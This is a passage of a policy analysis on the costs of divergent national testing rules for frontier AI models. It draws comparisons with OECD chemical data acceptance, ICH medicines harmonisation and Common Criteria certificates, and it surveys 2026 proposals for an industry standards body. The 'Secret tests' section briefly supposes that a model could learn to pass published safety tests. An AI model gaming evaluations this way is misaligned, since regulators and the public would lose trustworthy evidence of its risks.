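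SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, divided the hours among 15 companies and got about 333 hours each. It objected that, in its members' experience, quarterly reports of this kind take considerably longer. Neither side was neutral, since the department wanted the rule and SIIA's members might have had to write the reports. But even if the true figure were five times as high, or about 1,670 hours, the work would cost each company around $500,000 a year at an assumed $300 an hour.

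Different deadlines add some legal work after release. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. If Heron causes an incident that also falls under the Illinois and California laws, its developer must file three reports about the same facts, each by a different deadline.

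Much of this writing can serve more than one authority, as OpenAI showed with its joint framework for the EU and California.

### The cost of rules and the cost of divergence

The Future Society's compliance cost estimate of €1.41 million is only 0.07% of the €2 billion it thought a developer would invest in a model of that size. This percentage is a little misleading, because the €2 billion includes the full purchase price of chips that the developer can reuse. If the chips and other hardware served four such models, the investment per model would fall to about €536 million, and the compliance cost would be 0.26% of that, which is still very small.

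The European Commission's impact assessment gave a much larger percentage, estimating that the Act would add 6–10% to investment in high-risk AI systems, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and usually cost far less to build than a frontier model. A fixed cost of €360,000 is 6% of a €6 million project but only 0.02% of a €2 billion one, so project size helps explain the difference between the two estimates.

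Both estimates measure the cost of having rules at all. Even if every country adopted the AI Act word for word, Heron's developer would still pay that cost once.

IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) summarises a survey of more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at major financial institutions. They put the cost of inconsistent national rules at 5–10% of annual turnover, and 51% said it had drawn resources away from risk management. IFAC, which represents accountants, ran the survey with Business at OECD, a lobby group that represents companies at the OECD but is not part of it.

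The survey suggests that divergence can be expensive, but its figures are weak. The respondents estimated their own costs, and the organisations that surveyed them were campaigning for more uniform rules. Nobody compared the respondents' companies with similar ones that faced uniform rules.

The percentages also don't apply to AI testing. Financial companies have to follow rules on their capital, trading and accounts every day, in every country where they operate. For an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue, 5–10% would be $1–2 billion a year, a thousand times The Future Society's estimate for one model. Testing four models a year in ten countries without sharing any work would still cost far less than that.

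### A simple model

Let F be the cost of one full set of tests, a the administrative cost of dealing with one jurisdiction, and n the number of jurisdictions. Let s be the share of F that each later jurisdiction saves the developer by accepting earlier evidence. The total cost is then:

(a + F) + (n − 1)(a + (1 − s)F)

Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million, each jurisdiction adds $0.5 million in other costs, and a developer wants to sell its model in four jurisdictions. If none of them accepts another's evidence, the developer pays $22 million. If it can reuse evidence to avoid 80% of the testing cost in each jurisdiction after the first, it pays $10 million. If one set of tests satisfies all four, it pays $7 million.

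Satisfying the first jurisdiction costs $5.5 million of the $22 million. Paperwork for the other three costs another $1.5 million, and repeated testing costs the remaining $15 million. A common test can therefore save at most $15 million, because each government will still want its own forms.

The Future Society's estimates give smaller totals. If F is €1.05 million, for internal and outside evaluations, and a is €0.36 million, complying in four jurisdictions costs €5.7 million with no shared evidence, €3.1 million with 80% savings and €2.5 million with one set of tests. Even these totals may be too high, because most of the €0.36 million pays for a quality management system that could probably serve all four. They may also be too low, because The Future Society allowed very little expert time and no laboratory trials. I would guess that F is a few million dollars for a frontier model that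 gets a thorough assessment, so $5 million is high but not absurd.

The value of s matters more, and for most current rules it is already close to 1. The three American state laws and the EU Code don't prescribe particular tests, so Heron's developer can use the same results for all of them, and Britain pays for its own tests. The developer's bill is therefore probably much closer to $7 million than to $22 million. It could reach $22 million if each government prescribed a different test and made the developer pay.

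Governments can raise s without agreeing on a common test. Hugging Face complains in an article that a laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for the same evaluation because earlier testers published only a score. If the first tester shared full records in a standard format, the others could spend their money on new evaluations. The article promotes one such format, but the argument doesn't depend on which format is adopted.

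In the model, repeated tests also have no value, which overstates the case for a single test. If a second test cost $5 million and had a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $200 million in damage, it would prevent $10 million in damage on average, twice its cost.

### What waiting costs

Suppose three of the four governments each want 30 days to review Heron before its release, while the fourth accepts a report on the day of release, as the EU does. Running the reviews one after another would take 90 days, 60 more than running them at the same time.

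That 60-day delay costs more than the $15 million of repeated testing if the developer loses more than $250,000 a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue sells about $55 million a day, so it would reach that threshold by losing about 0.5% of its sales. If a month's delay costs Heron's developer $50 million, as in the earlier example of a rival that doesn't wait, 60 days would cost $100 million. A company with $20 million in annual revenue would lose only $3.3 million even if it sold nothing for 60 days. Delay therefore costs more than repeated testing for large developers on most reasonable assumptions, but not for small ones.

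These are losses of sales, not profit, and some of the sales may be delayed rather than lost. Customers can keep paying for the previous model while they wait. Heron's developer also has less reason to fear losing customers if the rival has to go through the same reviews.

But models lose value quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and notes that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap. If Heron cost $500 million and will stay ahead of its rivals for six months, a two-month queue uses up a third of that lead, or about $167 million of the investment. The loss would be smaller if the developer used Heron for its own work while it waited.

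Reusing earlier test results saves money but can cause delay, because it usually means waiting for them. Britain, for example, can't accept an American result until the Americans have finished testing. Suppose reuse shortens each later review from 30 days to six, and each day before release costs the developer $1 million.

| How the reviews work | Tests and paperwork | Days before release | Total cost |
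|---|---|---|---|
| No shared evidence, in turn | $22m | 90 | $112m |
| No shared evidence, at the same time | $22m | 30 | $52m |
| 80% savings from shared evidence, in turn | $10m | 42 | $52m |
| One test that everyone accepts | $7m | 30 | $37m |

If each day of delay costs the developer $1 million, its total cost is the same whether three governments repeat each other's tests at the same time or reuse each other's results in turn. If a day costs more, the developer should prefer the repeated tests. It could avoid the choice if all three governments relied on evidence it produced before the reviews began, but then they would be trusting the company to test itself.

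In this example, having governments test at the same time saves $60 million, and having them adopt one test saves only another $15 million. A large developer should therefore care more about when governments get the model than about whether their tests match. A promise from each government not to make the others wait would be enough for simultaneous testing, even without a single standard.

### Products withheld from a country

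A developer may decide that selling in a country isn't worth the cost. Suppose Heron would earn $4 million in profit in a small country, before paying $5.5 million for the country's own full set of tests and the paperwork. The developer would stay out. If the country accepted enough foreign evidence to avoid 80% of the tests, the cost would fall to $1.5 million and the developer would probably sell there. The developer loses little by staying out of such a market, so most of the harm falls on the people and businesses who can't buy Heron.

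It is hard to find a product that a developer withheld because countries' testing requirements differed. Three delayed launches in Europe involved privacy or competition law instead. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information. A year later, Meta put off launching its AI assistant in Europe after the same regulator asked it to delay training on users' posts. In June 2024, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for delaying its Apple Intelligence features in Europe.

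The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so none of these companies was waiting to complete a test the Act required. Worry about future rules may have contributed, but privacy and competition law are enough to explain the delays. A common standard for testing models' biology and hacking abilities would not have brought any of the three products to Europe sooner.

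Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 didn't arise from a difference between two governments' tests either.

These cases are evidence that governments can impose large costs on developers, but none is a convincing case of divergence. In a convincing case, a finished model that one government had already tested would have to pass a different test for the same danger before it could be released in a second country. The remedy for the cases here would be clearer rules on access, privacy or competition.

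### Small and open-weight developers

In a post about its letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "large firms can absorb" compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI was arguing against duplicate rules, so this admission is fairly good evidence that it could afford them.

The Future Society's figures show the same difference. Compliance costs €1.41 million for its largest example model and about €0.82 million for a model trained with a hundredth of the computing (10²⁴ operations). That is 0.07% of the investment in the larger model and 1.34% of the investment in the smaller one. Having five employees work on compliance for three months would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but would take up an eighth of a ten-person company's working time for the year.

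In the simple model, $22 million is 0.11% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 4.4% for one that earns $500 million. It is more than the whole budget of a developer that spends $20 million. A single accepted set of tests would cost that developer $7 million, or 35% of its budget. A common standard would therefore help small developers, but an exemption would help them much more.

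Most small developers are already exempt from the main requirements. The three state laws impose their main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule to apply only to "well-resourced technology companies". Divergent requirements are therefore most likely to hurt companies that have just grown past a threshold, because they have to meet the same duties as OpenAI with much less money. Companies approaching a threshold may delay a larger model to stay below it.

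Companies that adapt other developers' models could face similar problems if lawmakers extended testing duties to them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep such companies out of the market or force them to leave. Others might ignore the rules if they lacked the resources to comply or thought nobody would catch them. A government that required full testing of every modified version of Heron could get fewer models tested than one that asked for a short, cheap check.

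Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often have lower computing costs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that running Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, cost $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $3 on each of two open models, at April 2025 prices. But a developer whose model is cheap to run must still pay specialists the same rates to design the tests and interpret the results.

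Reporting rules can also be a poor fit for open-source projects. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the Commerce Department's rule could burden these projects disproportionately because they aren't owned or possessed in traditional ways. If volunteers in five countries train a model together, it may be unclear who has to file the report. The objection is less persuasive for open models from large companies such as Meta, because those models have an obvious owner.

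Some costs of inconsistency for open models are not caused by governments. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety, lists a lack of standardisation among the things that make safe deployment slower and more expensive. This particularly affects companies that build on open models, because most closed models sold as online services already include some filters. Common safety software would help these companies more than an agreement between the US and UK governments on how to test Heron would.

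An open release is also harder to adapt to different national rules. If Britain requires stronger filters than the United States, Heron's developer can add them for British customers or keep the model out of Britain. But once the developer publishes the weights, people in both countries can download the same model and remove its safeguards. To comply with every country's rules, a developer would have to meet the strictest ones and wait for the slowest review before releasing the weights anywhere.

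Many developers won't submit a model for testing before release unless the law forces them to. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 before the British and American institutes tested it, and the institutes used their own staff. Moonshot therefore avoided most of the expense and all of the delay of a review before release, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model had it for a week before the testers published their results.

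## How chemicals, medicines and security products avoid repeated testing

Testing one new pesticide costs about €21.5 million, several times what a thorough assessment of Heron would probably cost. Chemical companies pay most of this only once, even if they sell the pesticide on three continents, because governments agreed in 1981 to accept each other's test data. Medicines and secure computer products have separate arrangements that are less demanding for member countries.

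### Chemicals: one study for every regulator

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, began working on chemical safety in 1971 with a few known hazards, such as mercury. This approach soon proved too slow, because thousands of new chemicals reached the market every year. Countries also began writing their own testing rules. If one country required rats to be dosed for 28 days and another required 35, a company might have to run nearly the same study twice.

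The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally binds member countries to accept test data from one another's laboratories for their own assessments, provided the laboratories follow the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The OECD adopted the decision ten years after it began its work on chemicals, but less than three years after it set up the programme that drafted the rules.

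Suppose a company wants to sell a new weedkiller in Canada and Japan. It hires a laboratory, where a study director signs a plan before the work starts. The laboratory follows the published method and keeps its raw data, and staff outside the study check that the study follows the principles. The company then sends the same study to both governments, and neither can demand a repeat just because the work was done abroad. But each country interprets the results for itself, so Canada may approve the weedkiller while Japan refuses it. Japan can also require a study of fish that Canada doesn't require.

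The company pays for these studies and may own the laboratory, so the system relies on inspection. The members agreed in 1989 that each country would inspect its laboratories and audit their studies. According to the Government of Canada, they also agreed that the duty to accept data would cover only studies from countries that do this. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years, as the OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* explains. A company can complain to the OECD if a government rejects a valid study. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and seven have joined fully, including Brazil, India and South Africa.

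### Where the €309 million comes from

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated that its chemicals work saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year, after costs. The OECD calculated this by imagining that each region had developed slightly different test methods. It estimated from surveys of companies that regulators would then reject 30–35% of foreign data, and that companies would have to repeat those tests in each further region where they sold the product.

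| Product | New substances a year | Testing cost for each | Share repeated | Further regions | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 11 | €21.5m | 35% | 2.5 | €206.9m |
| Biocides, such as disinfectants | 14 | €5m | 35% | 2.5 | €61.3m |
| Industrial chemicals | 332 | €0.19m | 30% | 2 | €44.7m |

The pesticide saving is the product of the first four numbers in its row (11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5). The figure for industrial chemicals also includes about €6.8 million for laboratory tests that computer predictions made unnecessary. Smaller items bring the total to €317.9 million. The OECD then subtracted €8.4 million for its own costs and for national delegates' time and travel, which leaves €309.5 million.

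The estimated saving depends heavily on the share of tests that companies would have to repeat. If regulators rejected only 10% of foreign data, the same calculation would give a net saving of roughly €90 million. The OECD considers its estimate conservative, because countries are unlikely to accept as much data from unfamiliar methods as the estimate assumes. But the companies that answered the surveys benefit from the system, and nobody can observe what would happen without it.

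The OECD's €309 million estimate leaves out the savings from avoiding delays. Industry sources thought delays might cost as much as repeated tests, because a pesticide that arrives late can miss a whole growing season. The estimate also leaves out medicines and any gain to public health from regulators having time to assess more chemicals. But the OECD didn't subtract what governments spend on inspecting laboratories, or what laboratories spend on meeting the standard. The true figure could therefore be much higher or lower, though it is probably higher because delays are so expensive.

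The 35% figure can also correct the simple cost model for AI, in which four governments accepted none of each other's test evidence and Heron's developer spent $15 million on repeated tests. If the governments rejected only 35% of each other's evidence, as the OECD assumes for pesticides, the repeated tests would cost $5.25 million (3 × 0.35 × $5 million).

Using a common format for paperwork saves companies far less than not repeating tests. With the OECD's common format, a company's second application for a pesticide costs 30% as much to prepare as the first, instead of 60%. Across the industry, this saves about €2 million a year, roughly 1% of what companies save by not repeating pesticide tests. A common report template for AI would make results easier to compare, but it probably wouldn't save developers much money.

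### Medicines: agreed methods, separate decisions

Drug companies had a similar problem in the 1980s, when Europe, Japan and the United States had different technical requirements. A company that wanted to sell a medicine in all three often had to repeat slow and expensive tests. In April 1990, regulators and companies from the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It had produced nearly 70 guidelines by 2021, according to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021).

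Experts from regulators and industry draft each ICH guideline together. Once all the members agree on the draft, the regulators consult the public in their own countries, adopt a final text and put it into effect. Companies help write the rules but have no vote on the final version, and a 2012 change gave regulators the final say. An AI standards body could copy this arrangement to answer Aidan Gomez's complaint that the leading laboratories want to write the rules, although companies would still have some influence over the draft.

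The OECD's laboratory principles also cover non-clinical safety studies of medicines. For trials in people, a 1996 ICH guideline sets out the duties of researchers, sponsors and ethics boards. ICH has no inspectors, so national regulators check whether companies and hospitals follow the guideline. After testing, a company puts its evidence into the Common Technical Document, a shared application format that ICH agreed in 2000, and sends it to each regulator. A regulator can draw on a trusted counterpart's assessment but still makes its own decision, according to *Harmonizing health*, a web post by the European drug industry group EFPIA.

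Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ICH's total savings comparable to the OECD's. When companies began using the common format, Coghill, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, quoted a claim that converting an American application to European standards took two to six months. A spokeswoman for Biogen, which had just filed an application in the new format, said there was no way to know how much time or money it would save. The delay probably matters more than the paperwork, because a drug's patent keeps running while the company waits.

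Joel Lexchin, a Canadian health policy professor, told The Medicine Maker in *Harmonization Regulation Goes Global* that money is the main force behind harmonisation, since faster approval gives companies more time to sell a drug under patent. Patients probably gain too when a good drug arrives sooner, but not when regulators miss a problem that a further trial would have found.

Regulators have also been slow to put agreed guidelines into practice. Surveys found that they had implemented 47% of a group of five guidelines in 2019, 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024, according to RAPS's *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*. The group includes the common application format, which was 24 years old in 2024. Some regulators also modify the guidelines. RAPS's *ICH survey shows wide adoption of guidelines* reports that they all considered their changes justified, though regulators are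 likely to defend their own decisions.

One ICH guideline would suit AI particularly well. It covers trials that recruit patients in several regions, so that one trial can support applications to many regulators. If Britain, Canada and Japan planned a single uplift study of Heron and each recruited a third of the novices, all three could use the whole result. Each could also check whether its own participants did unusually well or badly, though the smaller samples would make that comparison less reliable.

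### Security products: certificates up to a limit

Governments that buy firewalls or smart cards want evidence that these products resist attack. In the early 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries had their own criteria for judging security, so a manufacturer could need several evaluations of one product. In 1993 governments began merging the criteria into a single set, the Common Criteria, and a broad arrangement for recognising each other's certificates followed in May 2000.

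The manufacturer first writes down what its product is supposed to protect against. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other participants accept. Participants also periodically check each other's certification bodies. Published estimates of the savings are hard to find.

Participants do not have to recognise every certificate, however. Laboratories can evaluate a product at seven levels of assurance, with more scrutiny at each level. Participants recognised certificates up to level 4 until the arrangement was revised in September 2014. Since then, they normally have to recognise certificates only up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's IT security agency. They must also recognise certificates from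 evaluations that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

A deeper evaluation usually leaves more to the evaluator's judgement, so it is harder for another country to know how much to rely on the certificate. Governments therefore narrowed automatic recognition after 14 years of experience with it. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* argued for shared profiles because they would produce "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results".

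Governments could most easily recognise each other's results from the cheapest tests of Heron, such as question sets that software can mark. They would save most by sharing the results of laboratory trials and long attacks on simulated networks, but those results would be harder to recognise because they depend much more on the skill of the people who run the tests.

Countries with no testers can still benefit from joining the arrangement. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a participant that accepts certificates but doesn't issue any, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). A country without an AI safety institute could join an agreement on AI tests in the same way. It would have to trust the other members' work, but it already has to, usually with less information.

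### Molecules stay the same, but models don't

Recognition of test results can work even when test methods change often, as AI tests do, if everyone knows which version a tester used. Test methods change in the other industries too. The OECD has more than 160 test guidelines and amends some of them almost every year. The shared profile for network devices went from a public draft to its first release in less than six months and had gone through several more versions by March 2020, according to the revision history in NIAP's *Collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2020).

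The larger difficulty is that an AI model can change quickly. A weedkiller's molecule stays the same, so a sound study from 1990 still describes it, but Heron's developer can change the model in a week. Security certificates handle this by covering a particular version of a product, and an AI agreement would have to do the same. It would also need a quick way to decide whether a small update requires new tests, because otherwise recognition would expire every time the developer fixed a fault.

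Governments would also have to work faster than ICH, so the network-device profile is a better model. ICH's guideline on trials in several regions took from June 2014 to November 2017, according to DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* (2021). If governments had started an AI guideline at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and worked at that speed, they would finish in April 2027.

Speed won't help where nobody has a good test method yet. The OECD could standardise a test for skin irritation because toxicologists already knew how to run one. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's June blueprint relies on evaluation methods that don't exist. This objection is strongest for loss of control and weakest for hacking, so an agreement could begin with hacking and add loss of control once researchers have tests good enough to recognise.

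### Who would inspect the AI testers?

AI has no equivalent of the OECD's inspections, in which foreign specialists regularly examine how each country supervises its laboratories. Many governments would also struggle to supervise domestic testers. In an assessment of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

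Inspection could still start among the few countries that test models now. Canadian and Japanese inspectors might visit CAISI, choose a finished test of Heron and trace its score of 89 back to the logs. They could check that the testers used the reported model version, made ten attempts per program and kept the failed runs. They wouldn't have to agree that ten attempts was the right number. Ten years between inspections would be far too long, though, for a centre that lost two directors in 2026.

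Inspecting a laboratory in this way mainly shows whether it followed its own plan and kept honest records, not whether the plan was good. When Singapore's institute scored Llama at 89.9% in maths, an inspector might have found complete records and missed the fault in the scoring. An agreement would therefore also need every institute to test the same older model occasionally and compare results, as the institutes did in their pilot.

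Inspection could make developers' own tests acceptable to governments. Chemical regulators accept studies that companies pay for because inspectors can check the laboratory and punish it for cheating. If AI developers accepted similar inspections, governments could use much of the evidence that exists before their reviews start.

### Secret tests

Chemical companies also have secrets, and the OECD has a legal instrument on exchanging confidential chemicals data, according to Business at OECD's *Chemicals Committee*. The OECD approved work on guidance for sharing safety data between companies only in November 2022, more than 40 years after its decision on mutual acceptance (OECD, 2023).

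But these secrets are mostly about the product and its data. The test methods are public, and publishing them does no harm because it doesn't change a chemical's results. Heron could learn to pass AI tests if they were published, and some biology questions are dangerous to publish. Governments would therefore have to accept results from AI tests they had never seen, which chemical regulators don't have to do.

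Inspectors could reduce this problem by reading the questions on the tester's premises without taking copies. A Canadian biologist with a security clearance could report that Britain's test was well made and covered the threats that matter to Canada. This would work among close allies, but the US government is very unlikely to show its classified hacking test to a Chinese inspector, and many friendly countries would be left out too. The Common Criteria arrangement lets a government refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar exception. If governments used it for every hacking and biology test, the agreement would leave few tests for them to recognise.

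### The freedom to decide

AI meets the last condition fairly easily, since both the institutes' network and OpenAI's proposals let each government decide what to do with the results. But this freedom also limits what developers would gain, because a government that must accept foreign data can still require tests that nobody else does and take as long as it likes to decide. A duty to accept data also would not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1.

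Governments would find it easier, though, to agree on common AI tests now than after each has written its own into law. Most OECD countries set up their notification systems for new chemicals only after 1982, by which time the common test methods already existed. AI is at a similar stage, because the EU Code and the American state laws still leave the choice of tests to developers. The timing seems to me a better argument for the developers' case than their complaints about present costs.

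### A proposal to certify countries

An agreement also has to give governments a reason to join and keep to it. The OECD's chemicals rule is legally binding, and its members get access to each other's markets in return. For AI, the academic paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries without a certified system of regulation be barred from importing the most advanced AI chips. An International AI Agency would grow out of the institutes' network, help countries make their rules compatible and monitor whether they enforce them.

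The agency would certify a country's whole system of oversight, whereas the other arrangements recognise individual studies or certificates. If this worked, Canada could rely on British tests because the agency had checked how Britain supervises its developers. The threat of losing chips would also give governments a much stronger reason to cooperate than saving a few million dollars per model.

Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades, and that the case for them would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips to train the best models. The agency would also have little leverage over the US government if it found American testing too weak or too secret to certify. A ban on imports puts pressure on countries that buy their chips from abroad, but American companies design most of the advanced chips and build most of the frontier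 models.

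## The standards body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of the second half of 2026 planning their own standards body, without waiting for governments to set up an agency like Belfield's. The original proposal was for a federally backed organisation that could eventually have kept models off the American market. By late September, the plan was for a private organisation with no government oversight.

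### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American body to test the most advanced models before release. He modelled the proposed body on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA and the government oversees it.

The standards body Hassabis proposed would test models for hacking, biological dangers, and deception and other risks from models that act on their own, according to TechCentral. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract top experts and pay for large-scale computing.

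Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States. The requirement would apply to every frontier model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin, but not to start-ups or academic systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the whole industry down if necessary.

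Thirty days is long enough for most tests of Heron, and would just cover the 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, that the EU Code describes as appropriate for most risks. It is far too short for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', which took a whole summer. Heron could therefore pass after thorough testing on hacking but with only written evidence on biology.

While the tests were voluntary, Hassabis expected developers to take part for the prestige, because being tested would mark them as among the leaders. That could attract developers that expect to do well, but it gives those that expect to do badly little reason to join.

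The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. It appealed to them partly because in June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models overnight. Under Hassabis's plan, testers would have checked Fable 5 against a published protocol before its release, and Anthropic would have fixed later flaws through an agreed process. But the government would have kept its export-control powers, so it could still have ignored the protocol.

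### Amodei's agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. If Heron did badly on a hacking test ten days before its planned release, its developer could still release it during the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, but Amodei's agency could forbid the release.

Once Hassabis's tests became compulsory, the remaining difference between the two proposals would be who employs the testers. A private body could offer salaries that a government agency can't match, which matters because few people can design a good biology test. A public agency wouldn't depend on the developers for money, but it would depend on politicians, and CAISI's $10 million budget and loss of directors show how that dependence can weaken an agency.

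Amodei's agency would also need an act of Congress. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat backed the agency, four Republican senators would be enough to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law could pass the Senate but would be very hard to protect from a veto. Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and Sriram Krishnan, his senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

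### From a public body to a private one

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks between the companies, which began before the public alarm about AI safety in September. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

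The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. If this is right, the companies are setting their own standards at least partly because Washington declined to regulate them.

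The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would also run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the authority to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

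The working group had also discussed possible leaders for the authority, including Krishnan, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was Joe Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

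Some news aggregators have since reported a formal launch, but as of early December 2026 neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have confirmed it. The reported launch window is still open, so the authority may not be ready yet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covers a White House meeting on 3 December with all three companies. It lists deadlines for each company's own auditor and controls but doesn't mention a shared body.

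Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair. He plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Two organisations that already exist

The authority would join at least two other industry-backed organisations. The older one, the Frontier Model Forum, mainly pays for research and publishes guidance. The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* describes its early work, which included an update on red-teaming. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety researchers. By July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

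A standards body could copy the terms on which the Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Under those terms, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for tests of Heron and comment on the method, but couldn't change it or suppress the result.

The Linux Foundation hosts the other organisation, the Appia Foundation, which is meant to make international standards specific enough for assessors to check. For example, if a standard requires "adequate elicitation", a criterion might specify ten attempts per program and a record of each one. Two assessors examining Heron would then at least look for the same things.

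Appia's work could fit with the new authority's plan to certify auditors if Appia wrote the criteria and the authority checked that auditors could apply them. But if the authority wrote its own criteria, Heron's developer might have to satisfy two industry standards as well as several governments. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding new institutions.

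### Who could stop Heron's release?

The designs differ most in what happens after a bad result. The entries for Amodei's agency assume that it would work much like the Federal Aviation Administration, on which he modelled it.

| Design | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | The body, under a mostly independent board | The body | Nobody at first, but later a failed test would keep a model out of the US market |
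| Amodei's agency | The agency | The agency or testers it supervises | The agency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority sets standards for tests | Undecided | No power announced |
| Appia Foundation | Standards bodies, with criteria from Appia | Outside assessors | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Mostly the researchers it funds | The same researchers | Nobody |

The comparison with FINRA overstates the new authority's power. American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government commission has to approve its rules. A broker who dislikes a decision can't leave FINRA and keep trading, but Heron's developer could leave a voluntary authority as soon as it got a bad score.

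Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former chair of the US communications regulator, similarly argued that international bodies that set rules for banks and against money laundering worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, said of the White House Accord that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

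The companies could give the authority some power by contract. If Heron's developer would gain $50 million by releasing a month early with a weak filter, a penalty of more than $50 million would make waiting more profitable. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and they could agree to drop the penalty once it became inconvenient for all of them.

An authority with no power to punish could still be useful if it published its results. A hospital might refuse to buy Heron after reading that its filters had failed, and an insurer might refuse to cover the hospital if it bought Heron anyway. This works only if the developer cannot keep a bad result secret.

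### Why another country would accept the result

A British minister who received a reassuring report on Heron would want to know who backed it. The US government would back a report from Amodei's agency, and it could sign an agreement with Britain and be held to it. The White House could also pressure the agency, as it has pressured CAISI.

A private authority would be freer to publish than CAISI is now, which could make it more credible abroad. But its founders would be three of the companies whose models it dealt with. Even Hassabis's original board had no seats for foreign governments. TechCentral, a South African publication, complained that it gave African governments no voice in deciding which models reach their markets.

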